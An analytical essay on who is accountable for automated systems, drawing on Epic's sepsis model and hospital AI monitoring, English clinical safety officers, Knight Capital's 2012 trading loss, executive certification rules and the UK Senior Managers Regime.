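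Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the condition above one who does not, so random guessing would score 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined outside tests covering about 923,000 patients and got 0.65. In one of those tests, scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals, so none of the nine could have learned its own score from Epic or from another hospital.

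In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four American health systems and found scores between 0.82 and 0.92. It performed better than the old model at all four, but still needed different settings at each. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would need to raise an alert at a risk score of 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare at 37. If Michigan used Emory's setting, it would miss more cases.

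The share of alerts that are correct also varies. If *s* is the share of sepsis cases the model flags, *c* the share of other patients it correctly leaves alone, and *p* the share of all patients who develop sepsis, then the share of flagged patients who develop it is

*sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)].

At Michigan, 4.1% of patients developed sepsis. The model flagged 60% of them and 17% of the other patients. At those rates, 410 out of 10,000 patients would develop sepsis, and the model would flag 246 of them along with about 1,630 other patients, so only 13% of its flags would be right. At Emory, 25% of its flags were right.

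In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the original model. According to Vaidya's report in the trade press, Epic responded to the meta-analysis that most of the studies tested its first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate models locally. That advice helps only if someone at the hospital carries out the validation.

### Monitoring that nobody had taken on

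For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), Owens, Griffen and Damaraju asked 21 experts how clinical AI is monitored once it is in use. Ten were clinical informaticists, who specialise in hospitals' data and software, five were legal or ethics experts, three were computer scientists and three were clinicians. All did some academic research, and two were based outside the United States.

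Most of the institutions that Owens and colleagues studied monitored models informally. A chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier nobody had monitored anything, so the officer's team settled for checking once a year. A doctor at another large health system described putting a tool into use and later comparing its performance with the published figures. Some teams tracked drift on dashboards and retrained models whose predictions moved outside set limits. But the researchers found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining models, even at large academic hospitals that were building them.

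No profession saw monitoring as its own job. A machine-learning researcher doubted that researchers should have to make sure a deployment was going well. Interviewees thought IT departments were too busy keeping older software running. That left clinicians, and a legal expert compared relying on them to taking every player except the goalkeeper off a football field. Engineers who learned how a model worked often left for better-paid jobs. Owens and colleagues call this a responsibility vacuum, a term Romanchuk and Bondar borrow for their formal model of code review. In the hospital study, it means that several professions are involved but none claims the work of maintenance.

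The interviews give direct evidence that faults last longer when nobody is looking for them. One computer scientist had worked in the IT department of a medical institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months, and nobody noticed until a researcher complained that the data made no sense. The system was not AI, but a gradual decline in a model's accuracy could be even harder to spot.

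Another interviewee described how a fault affecting a small group of patients can stay hidden because each nurse sees only one odd case. Suppose a hospital treats 24 such patients a year and a model is wrong for half of them. If 60 nurses share the 12 errors, each nurse will see one about every five years. If the nurses recognised and reported the errors, a named owner who collected their reports could see all 12 within a year, even without any power over the model.

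The harm to patients is harder to measure. Owens and colleagues cite a widely used algorithm for allocating extra care that cut the number of Black patients who qualified by more than half, because it predicted the cost of their care instead of their need for it. They do not show that a named owner at any hospital would have caught this. The account of the laboratory is one person's recollection and does not include what happened to the patients. But even if few injuries were recorded, that would be weak reassurance, because these hospitals were not collecting the data that would reveal them.

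### Why the work went undone, and what interviewees proposed

Nearly all the interviewees knew about drift and flawed data, so ignorance of these problems does not explain the neglect. They described institutions that hurried to install new models for fear of being "left behind". Owens and colleagues add a second explanation, strategic ignorance, in which an institution avoids learning about failures because the law does not always hold it liable for harm it did not know about. The interviews support the first explanation more directly. The second rests largely on earlier sociological research, although it would explain why knowledge of the problem led to so little monitoring.

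Staff time is also scarce. *The Wild West of Medicine*, a study based on interviews with 22 practitioners in Britain and the United States, found that some clinicians had taken on AI governance, often as volunteers. Radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* generally wanted vendors and hospitals to share responsibility for monitoring, and two thought vendors should compensate hospitals for the information hospitals provide.

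One person interviewed by Owens and colleagues wanted the equivalent of a car's service manual, with a check for drift every three months. Another suggested a new, well-paid job maintaining models. A third recommended a broad team that included patients and nurses, partly so that its members could "share the blame together" if they got something wrong. Such a team could bring in useful knowledge but would also recreate the problem of many hands.

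The most detailed proposal draws on laboratory regulation. Under American rules known as CLIA, a hospital laboratory must check that a test works locally, even if it has worked elsewhere. The laboratory must also undergo inspections and appoint a director, who can delegate tasks but has to file reports. The proposal therefore combines a named person with required work and outside scrutiny. It is not foolproof. The laboratory that produced wrong results for six months probably had such a director if it was in an American hospital.

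### How many American hospitals test their models

National surveys give a more favourable picture than the interviews. In 2024, 71% of American hospitals reported using predictive AI in their health records, up from 66% a year earlier (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). The table shows how many of these hospitals had evaluated their models with their own data.

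| Evaluation | At least a few models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring after installation | 79% | Not asked | 58% |

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* gives 2023 figures of 61% for accuracy testing and 44% for bias testing. These closely match the 2023 figures for testing all or most models, so comparing them with the 2024 figures of 82% and 74% would exaggerate the improvement.

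The hospitals reported their own testing, and about half of those invited responded. A brief yearly look at a dashboard and a thorough test could both count as monitoring. Between 15% and 21% of hospitals, depending on the question, said they did not know, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT. Facilities for testing may also be limited. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, reported that 93% of health systems use AI but fewer than half have a dedicated data environment for testing it.

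Only 3% of hospitals said none of the listed people or bodies was accountable for evaluating models. About 74% named more than one, and 58% named at least three. The most common answer was a special committee, at 66%, while 55% named a senior executive. Hospitals therefore normally have someone accountable on paper. This is compatible with what Owens and colleagues found, because when several parties are accountable, each can leave the work to the others. Chang and colleagues do not compare testing rates by the number of accountable parties, so we cannot tell from the survey whether a single owner would do better.

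Among independent hospitals, 41% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in a larger system. A hospital system can employ specialists and share their work among its members, so the gap probably reflects differences in staff and money at least as much as willingness to test.

### England's clinical safety officers

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) requires both the manufacturer of health software and the organisation that installs it to have a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety. The officer must assess how the product could harm patients, how severe the harm could be and what would reduce it. Two standards under the Health and Social Care Act 2012 set these requirements, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that install the software.

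*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* describes a clinical safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a technology is acceptably safe in a particular setting. A manufacturer can reuse one safety case for all its customers, but every hospital needs its own. The hospital's assessment must also cover updates and the product's eventual removal, so its duty continues after installation.

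An NHS organisation must have the manufacturer's assurance before it buys a product, and must complete its own assurance before deploying it. The rules therefore allow an officer who finds a product unsafe to delay its purchase or deployment. According to *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025), however, officers often have to challenge senior decision-makers during a purchase, which requires confidence and independence. Senior management retains overall accountability for what the organisation deploys.

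In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Of these, 178 reported a total of 14,747 deployments of digital health tools of all kinds, not only AI. Among the deployments with usable data, 17.3% had both safety cases, 13.3% had one and 70.1% had neither. The percentages total slightly more than 100% because different numbers of organisations answered each question. At a typical NHS trust, about a quarter of tools had both safety cases.

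A tool without safety documentation is not necessarily dangerous. A council of safety officers has argued that systems which have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that serious faults can stay hidden for years. One supplier's version of QRISK2, which estimates the risk of heart disease and stroke, misclassified patients from 2009 to 2016, affecting at least 260,000 people. Having the documentation does not prove that a tool is safe either, because some organisations fill in a template or copy another hospital's safety case without adapting it.

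### A name, staff time or a consequence

English law already requires a named role, so the lack of one is the least convincing explanation for these results. Some organisations may still have had nobody in the post. The requests covered the number of tools and safety cases, but not the number of officers or their hours, so they cannot rule this out.

Lack of time could explain much of the shortfall. The median trust reported 49 tools. If a quarter have both safety cases, about 37 still need work. If each of those took an officer five days, the total would be 185 days. A full-time officer could finish within a year, but one with a day a week would need about four years, while new tools and updates kept arriving. The work is feasible with enough staff, since one trust with 50 tools reported that all of them had both safety cases.

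There is also little outside pressure to find that time. No central body monitors compliance, so the officer and the trust have no regular outside forum, in Bovens's sense, to answer to. One organisation told Oskrochi and colleagues that it reviewed older systems only after a serious incident or when they were developed further. Another did not ask suppliers for their safety documents when buying software. A harmed patient could cite the lack of documents in court, but too late to prevent the injury.

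In principle, the English standards do not reward strategic ignorance, because deploying a tool without a safety case breaks the rules whether or not anyone gets hurt. Oskrochi and colleagues want outside enforcement and a central, preferably public, database of manufacturers' safety cases. England seems to need both enforcement and more staff time. Enforcement alone would probably produce more copied templates, and managers could easily take back extra hours that nobody outside checks. The American hospitals in the interviews also need to decide which of their many accountable people will do the work.

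### The six conditions

Clinical safety officers are weakest on time and motive, but their understanding is also in doubt. They typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online. Judging a model in use can require more than that, because the model affects the evidence used to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which can make the model look more accurate than it is.

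To monitor an AI system in use, a hospital needs staff to report odd results and someone to compare them. An officer who writes a safety case before installation and then hears nothing from the wards will not know if the model has drifted.

Owners have limited authority and technical means to change models because hospitals buy many of them. In 2024, 80% of American hospitals with predictive AI used models from their health-record supplier. An owner can usually change the alert threshold, silence repeated alerts or switch the model off, but has to ask the supplier to fix it. Switching a model off can also be difficult. Wong and colleagues could not test both sepsis models side by side with the alerts hidden from staff, because the hospitals relied on those alerts to care for patients.

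## Knight Capital: a chief executive's certificate and 45 minutes of trading

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, when faulty software traded far more shares than its customers had asked for. Five months earlier its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, had signed a certificate about the firm's safeguards, as a federal rule required. The same rule required automatic limits on the firm's orders, so the case lets us compare a senior person's duty with a technical limit. Knight's software was conventional automation, not AI, and followed instructions that programmers had written.

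The fullest account of that morning is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

### The server that a technician missed

Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges to fill them. The router had once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares already traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counting step elsewhere in the router and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when a parent order had been filled.

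The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight's programmers wrote code for it that was meant to replace Power Peg. They reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had previously switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

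The first warnings came at 8:01 on 1 August, when an internal system began emailing a group of Knight's staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the parent orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not tell the router. The router made more than 4 million trades from 212 parent orders, about 19,000 for each. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

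*Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* reports that some employees and exchange officials alerted Knight's managers within minutes. A news report quoted on Slashdot adds that the exchange called at about 9:35 and several more times before deciding to cut Knight off. In Bloomberg News's *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*, two people briefed on the matter said Knight's staff searched eight sets of software for the cause. The staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and Power Peg started on those servers too.

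### What each step of escalation would have cost

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. In the hypothetical example below, a firm in Knight's position loses money at that average rate while it passes the problem up a chain of command. Each person takes five minutes to understand the problem before calling the next.

| Time | Person who has just finished looking at the problem | Loss so far |
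|---|---|---|
| 9:35 | Trader | $51 million |
| 9:40 | Trader's supervisor | $102 million |
| 9:45 | Technology manager | $153 million |
| 9:50 | Head of trading | $204 million |
| 9:55 | Chief executive | $256 million |

Each step costs about $51 million. If the trader is allowed to switch the router off at 9:35, the firm loses $204 million less than if only the chief executive is allowed to. The Associated Press (2012) reported that Joyce had knee surgery the day before and returned to work during the crisis, so reaching him might have taken even longer.

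The real losses did not build up evenly. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that trading in all stocks on the New York exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. It peaked at six times the average at 9:58. The early minutes therefore probably cost Knight less than $10 million each and the later ones more, so stopping early would have saved even more than the table suggests. The final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could close its positions. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the shares at a discount.

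### What the rule required and what Knight had

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice the fault, the program will already have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

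The rule therefore requires brokers to block excessive or erroneous orders automatically, before they reach an exchange. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the limits, so it cannot leave a customer or supplier to set them. It must also review its safeguards at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that the safeguards comply with the rule and that the review took place.

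The SEC did not accuse Knight of giving up control of its limits to anyone else. It found fault with the rest.

| Requirement | What the SEC found at Knight | Could it have stopped the trading? |
|---|---|---|
| Block orders that exceed capital limits | Limits existed, but exceeding them did not block orders | Yes |
| Block erroneous or duplicate orders | No check compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it | Yes |
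| Keep a written description of the safeguards | The description left out a trading desk until July 2012 | No |
| Review the safeguards every year | Reviewers did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned | Only by leading to a limit beforehand |
| Chief executive's certificate | It certified that Knight had "processes", not that it complied | Only by leading to a limit beforehand |

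One of the ineffective limits was a $2 million cap on the account where the unwanted shares piled up. This account temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight's unwanted positions eventually totalled $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a $2 million limit that blocked further orders would have stopped the router in under a second. If trading began at only a twentieth of that rate, the limit would have stopped it in about 16 seconds.

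Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions. With a $2 million limit, the same percentage loss would have been $140,000, plus any losses on orders already on their way to the exchanges. A limit that low might also have interrupted legitimate trading on busy days. But even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds at its average pace of trading, with a loss of around $7 million.

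The certificate signed in March could not have blocked an order in August, even if it had been worded correctly. The SEC accepted that the wording was an unintentional drafting error and that Joyce believed he was certifying compliance. The wording may have come from another certificate that brokers' chief executives must sign, under FINRA's *3130. Annual Certification of Compliance and Supervisory Processes*. FINRA is the industry body that oversees American brokers, and its standard text for that certificate states that the firm "has in place processes". The SEC had allowed brokers to combine the two certificates in one document if it contained the substance of both. With the right wording, Knight's certificate would have met the SEC rule's requirements for form, but it would have made a false statement about the firm's safeguards.

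### Whether the certificate could have worked earlier

Supporters can reply that certificates were never meant to stop an order in progress. A chief executive who must vouch for limits has a reason to set them carefully in advance, just as the manager who answers for the shop's refunds does. Unlike her, he can also fund the limits and overrule a trading desk that finds them inconvenient. The SEC gave a similar justification in 2010, saying that it wanted the most senior managers to take responsibility and expected the certificate to bring business and compliance staff together.

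Some commenters on the proposed rule objected that certification would divert supervisors from other work. Others wanted a chief risk officer, a chief compliance officer or an outside firm to sign. Someone closer to the systems might have known more about them than the chief executive, but would have had less power to fund changes. The SEC kept the requirement that the chief executive certify.

The rule led staff at Knight to review the safeguards, but the reviews largely consisted of listing existing controls and confirming that they worked. Before he signed, Joyce received a report with supporting certificates from eight senior employees, all of whom believed that Knight complied. He also knew that staff were still revising the written description. Neither he nor the eight employees had identified the router's missing limits.

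Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Joyce might have prevented the larger loss if he had used his certificate to demand an answer, but the SEC's findings contain no indication that he did.

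Knight is a single case from the first year or so of a new rule. If an executive at another firm had paid for a limit that then prevented a disaster, it would have attracted no attention. Knight's failure therefore cannot show how often certificates work. Company accounts provide better evidence, because far more executives have had to sign certificates for them.

### Evidence from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

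The United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after frauds at Enron and other large companies. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its periodic reports, and the SEC's implementing rule requires companies to regularly evaluate the controls behind those reports, according to GAO's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*. Researchers have since looked for effects on companies' accounts, investors and the executives themselves.

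The most encouraging result concerns certificates that companies chose to publish. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* found that companies with these certificates were less likely to use accounting choices to inflate their profits. But honest executives are probably more willing to sign, so the result does not establish that making everyone sign would make accounts more honest.

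Bruce Haslem, Utpal Bhattacharya and Peter Groznik found that certification did not affect how investors valued companies, Florida State University (2007) reported. Haslem explained that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". In a letter to the SEC from the University of California, Davis, Griffin reported that share prices became more volatile in the short term after certification, even allowing for investors' usual response to company filings. He had expected assurances about the accounts to calm prices over a longer period. Neither result rules out that certification improved checking inside companies, since investors may not have noticed the improvement or may already have expected it.

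Pozner, Mohliver and Moore had a stronger design for studying what happens to executives. They used Section 404 of the Act, which covers companies' internal controls over their accounts and exempts companies below a certain size. Companies just above and just below that size should otherwise be similar, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the law. After having to correct their published accounts, exempt companies replaced their chief executives more often than companies subject to the section. There was no such difference for chief financial officers, who are more directly responsible for the figures.

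Pozner and colleagues interpret the extra dismissals as largely symbolic. Their result suggests that certification can protect a chief executive after a failure, perhaps because the company can point to its certified controls instead of visibly replacing its leadership. That would weaken the motive that a personal certificate is supposed to create. The study covers dismissals, not whether the controls improved.

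The legal threat behind the signature is also weak. According to Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg's *Unflexed Muscle* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions from 2020 to 2024 accusing chief executives or chief financial officers of false certification, mostly at smaller companies. The agency brought 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years alone. In more than 20 years, it had never brought a case solely because an executive certified negligently, and apparently only one solely for knowingly certifying something false. The Steinbergs attribute this record to a deliberate policy, though few cases could also mean few violations. The threat may be even weaker now, because the SEC puts fraud ahead of technical violations and its enforcement has fallen drastically, according to Hodgkins in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics'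 Rationale*.

None of this research tested whether signing a certificate makes an executive install limits on software. It gives little reason to expect that a compulsory certificate will have that effect unless the limits are independently tested and there is a real prospect of consequences.

### Limits that nobody has tested

Automatic limits can fail too. Thirteen years after Knight's losses, FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) described brokers that set limits at unreasonable levels, exempted certain kinds of order, or let an exchange set their thresholds. Some could not produce a record of what they had examined in their annual review. The Market Access Rule requires a certificate from the chief executive of every such firm, so certification evidently did not prevent these faults. FINRA does not report how many firms had them.

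FINRA recommends that firms test whether "hard" blocks, which no one can override order by order, stop an order that breaks the limit. For "soft" blocks, which staff can release, it recommends that staff record their reasons and that a supervisor review them separately. It also wants firms to make sure that temporary increases in a limit expire. In its guidance page *Market Access Rule*, FINRA asks firms how they use tests of their limits for the chief executive's certificate. Unlike Knight's, a certificate based on such tests would require the executive to see the router block a bad order, or read a credible record of it doing so, before signing.

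### The six conditions

Joyce had the authority to pay for a limit, and more than a year passed between the rule's adoption and the losses. He got his information from subordinates who had not examined what would happen if the router failed. The certificate did not require him to understand the router or to have someone independent try to break it.

The staff on duty on 1 August had better information but almost no time. Senior employees saw the large position on a monitoring screen when the market opened. The screen did not display the limits, lagged when trading was heavy, and gave no automatic alerts. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the position came from. They did not need to know the cause to disconnect the router, but Knight had given them no guidance on when to do that. The firm could build an automatic stop, and had one for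 some of one trading group's strategies.

Fear of loss should have given Knight's leaders a strong motive to be careful long before any regulator got involved. The company put its direct loss at $461.1 million and took a further $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*). It survived through a $400 million rescue that gave new investors most of the company. Joyce left in July 2013, two days after Knight completed a merger (Los Angeles Times, 2013, *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown*).

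The SEC fined Knight $12 million, about as much as the firm had lost, on average, in every 70 seconds of the trading. The SEC's order named no individual as a respondent, whereas some countries place statutory duties on bank executives personally. The order also required Knight to hire an independent consultant to examine how the firm installed code and whether its capital limits blocked orders automatically. Knight could not dismiss the consultant without the SEC staff's approval, and had to carry out the consultant's recommendations or agree on an alternative.

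## Banks: named senior managers and senior risk officers

After a failure like Knight's, British regulators can fine a bank's executives as well as the bank, if the executives ran their part of the business without reasonable care. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees the safety of banks, shares this power with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers. Their rules for executives, the Senior Managers Regime, have applied to banks since 2016 and reached the rest of the financial sector in stages by 2019, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026).

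Banking has ten years of experience with named owners at the top of an organisation. Some banks also give their head of risk much more standing than others do, so researchers can test whether rank matters. Most of this evidence concerns loans and conventional software rather than AI.

### What the regime requires

A firm generally needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management function, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. It submits a statement of responsibilities listing the parts of the business that the person answers for. Many firms also keep a map showing how these statements fit together. The Bank of England explains that a firm must assign certain responsibilities to someone, including compliance with the rules on outsourcing. The regime deals with the problem of many hands much as Thompson proposed, by deciding in advance who will answer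 for a failure.

Regulators can act against a senior manager on two main grounds, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The first is that the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach. The second is that the manager broke a conduct rule. These rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their business under effective control and in line with regulation. In both cases, the regulator has to show that the manager fell short, and a bad outcome alone does not prove that.

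A regulator can fine the manager or ban them from senior jobs in finance. The Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for a senior manager to cause a bank to fail through a reckless decision.

These duties apply all year, whereas the certificate that Knight's chief executive signed recorded what he believed on one day. But they do not require a particular limit on any system. A senior manager could try to meet them by installing a limit, or by collecting documents suggesting everyone was careful.

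### TSB's new computer system

Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, when it replaced its computer systems in April 2018. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined him £81,620 five years later. Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* describes this as the first penalty for breaching the conduct rules for senior managers. TSB's software was not AI, but a bank that buys AI from a supplier has the same difficulty judging software it did not build.

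Abarca's duties were documented in unusual detail. His statement of responsibilities covered the bank's technology and the design and management of the move, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023). He was also responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS, the companies that built the new platform and would run it. TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the move would disrupt services. SABIS belonged to TSB's Spanish parent, Sabadell, and Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish arm before he joined TSB.

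SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, and TSB had no direct contracts with them. In October 2017 the chief risk officer warned the board in a monthly report that TSB still could not understand the risks it faced from SABIS and these subcontractors. TSB had already moved a few services to the new platform, including its mobile app and cash machines, and every move had run into problems. In some cases testing had missed a fault in the build. TSB did not formally reassess whether SABIS could manage the rest of the move.

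In the final weeks, the bank's assurance about SABIS passed along a chain of written statements.

| April 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4–5 | SABIS asks the four subcontractors it considers critical to confirm that they are ready, and three do |
| 5 | SABIS writes to Abarca that it expects to be ready, with some tests unfinished |
| 10 | The fourth subcontractor confirms; TSB's board meets to decide whether to give up its fallback, a copy of the old system |
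| 12 | TSB gives notice and loses the fallback |
| 17 | SABIS completes the remaining tests; Abarca signs a statement that SABIS is prepared |
| 18 | The board considers a 972-page memo recommending the move |
| 20–22 | TSB moves its customers to the new platform, and services fail almost immediately |

The failures affected all 550 branches and about 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not return to normal until December. It paid customers £32.7 million in redress, the Bank of England reported. The two regulators fined the bank itself £48.65 million in 2022.

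### Why the named owner did not stop the move

Abarca had the power to delay. TSB had planned to move its customers in November 2017, and the PRA acknowledges that he was instrumental in the decision to postpone. It also accepts that he and the bank intended throughout to move only when they were ready. The case therefore gives little reason to doubt his authority or his intentions. His mistake was to accept the supplier's account of its own readiness.

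That account became less informative at each step. The subcontractors' confirmations were partly predictions, and all but one listed tasks or tests still to be done. SABIS summarised the confirmations in its letter, and Abarca reduced the letter to one paragraph, which ended "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board relied on that paragraph. The letter was in an online store of evidence, not in the board's papers, so directors would not have seen it even if they had read the whole memo. The memo was dated four days before the meeting and would have taken about 32 hours to read at two minutes a page.

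Confirmations from four suppliers were weak evidence of readiness. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 85 subcontractors independently had a 99% chance of being ready. The chance that all four critical ones were ready would be 96% (0.99⁴), but the chance that all 85 were ready would be 43% (0.99⁸⁵). Most of the others could probably have failed without stopping the bank, but TSB had not done enough work to know which.

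It is not clear that more checking would have helped. TSB had a risk department, internal auditors and outside consultants who wrote more than 40 reports. Every member of the executive committee signed a statement of readiness, and the statements were identical except for Abarca's extra paragraph. In January 2018 the risk department warned that an April move would break three of the 15 principles TSB had adopted to reduce the danger. Senior people received the warnings, but no rule required TSB to delay the move until someone had dealt with them.

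Such a rule would have been closer to a technical limit. TSB could, for example, have kept its fallback until its own staff had seen the new platform carry a full day's traffic. This might not have prevented the failure. The direct causes were mainly faults in configuration, capacity and coding, and the PRA found only that Abarca's lapses contributed to the disruption.

### How often regulators punish a senior manager

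The PRA based the fine on Abarca's income of £777,357 in the tax year before the failure. It took 15% of that, £116,600, to reflect the seriousness of the breach, then subtracted 30% because he settled early. It considered raising the penalty to deter others but decided against it, so he paid the equivalent of about 38 days' income.

If another executive with the same income sees a 1% chance of such a fine, the expected cost is about £820, less than half a day's income. That is a weak reason to delay a project the whole bank wants to finish. Damage to the executive's career could be a much stronger reason, because an investigation can last for years and the regulator publishes the executive's name with an account of what they did wrong.

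Cases are also rare. Abarca's, the first under the conduct rules for senior managers, came seven years after the regime began. Regulators had fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, in 2018, but under a rule that also covers less senior staff. In April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, which expected more fines within one to two years. An open investigation may end without a penalty, though. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) discusses later cases about openness with regulators, including the FCA's later action against Staley, its action against Kristo Käärmann, who runs the payments company Wise, and its £99,600 fine on the chief executive of BancTrust, which is now before a tribunal. Of all these cases, only Abarca's is about the control of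 a technology system.

One such case in ten years is too little evidence to tell whether the regime constrains systems. Cases may be rare because the threat of punishment makes executives take more care, or because regulators find it hard to prove that an executive failed to take reasonable steps. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to study what happens inside firms.

### What executives report about themselves

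Australia introduced a similar system, the Banking Executive Accountability Regime, for its largest banks in 2018 and for smaller ones a year later. A broader law that also covers insurers and pension funds has since replaced it. Australian banks must name accountable executives and record what each one is responsible for. They must also hold back part of an executive's bonus for several years and reduce it if the executive fails in those duties. A bank can make that reduction without waiting for a regulator to win a case.

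In *Does Executive Accountability Enhance Risk Management and Risk Culture?*, Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023) studied the effects of the Australian regime through a survey and 41 interviews across 15 organisations. They found that it had led to more diligent risk management. This is the most direct evidence that naming senior people in advance can change how they work, and it fits the finding that pilots who felt accountable checked their automation more often.

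Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh, however, measured what people reported, and executives with a legal duty to be diligent have good reason to describe themselves as diligent. A public inquiry into misconduct by Australian banks was also under way when the regime began, and published its final report in February 2019. Embarrassment over the inquiry could have made executives more careful even without a new law. Because large banks joined the regime a year before small ones, researchers could compare how often the two groups' systems failed during that year. That would show whether diligence made the systems more reliable, although large and small banks differ in other ways.

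British regulators have mostly asked firms whether they think the regime works. In a PRA evaluation published in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said that it was having a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. The FCA reported that respondents to a later consultation broadly agreed that the regime was effective. These firms were describing their own conduct to their supervisor, and regulators have an interest in finding that their rules work.

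Inspections of automated controls have had less favourable results. In 2026 the FCA published a review of how more than 150 firms check customers and payments against sanctions lists. Software does much of this work and passes possible matches to staff. According to Simmons & Simmons, weaknesses in the firms' controls, including screening and the handling of alerts, were the most common root cause of reported breaches. Some firms depended heavily on outside suppliers or on another company in their group, as TSB had done. Several could not show that they had tested or effectively overseen the controls they relied on.

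The FCA's review shows that a firm can have an approved executive and a statement of responsibilities for years without knowing how well its automated checks work. The review did not compare the firms it covered with firms outside the regime, or with the same firms before the regime began, so their controls might have been even worse without named senior managers.

### Whether the risk officer's rank matters

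A chief risk officer is the executive who oversees the risks a bank takes, such as loans that borrowers may not repay. Banks differ in how much power they give this person. Some risk officers are among the top executives, while others report to a manager whose bonus depends on making more loans.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied about 70 large, publicly listed American banking groups between 1995 and 2010. They built an index of the strength of each group's risk management, which combined several facts:

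- whether the group had a chief risk officer, and whether that person was an executive
- whether the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's
- how experienced and how active the board's risk committee was

They measured danger by tail risk, which is the average fall in a group's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about 12 or 13 days.

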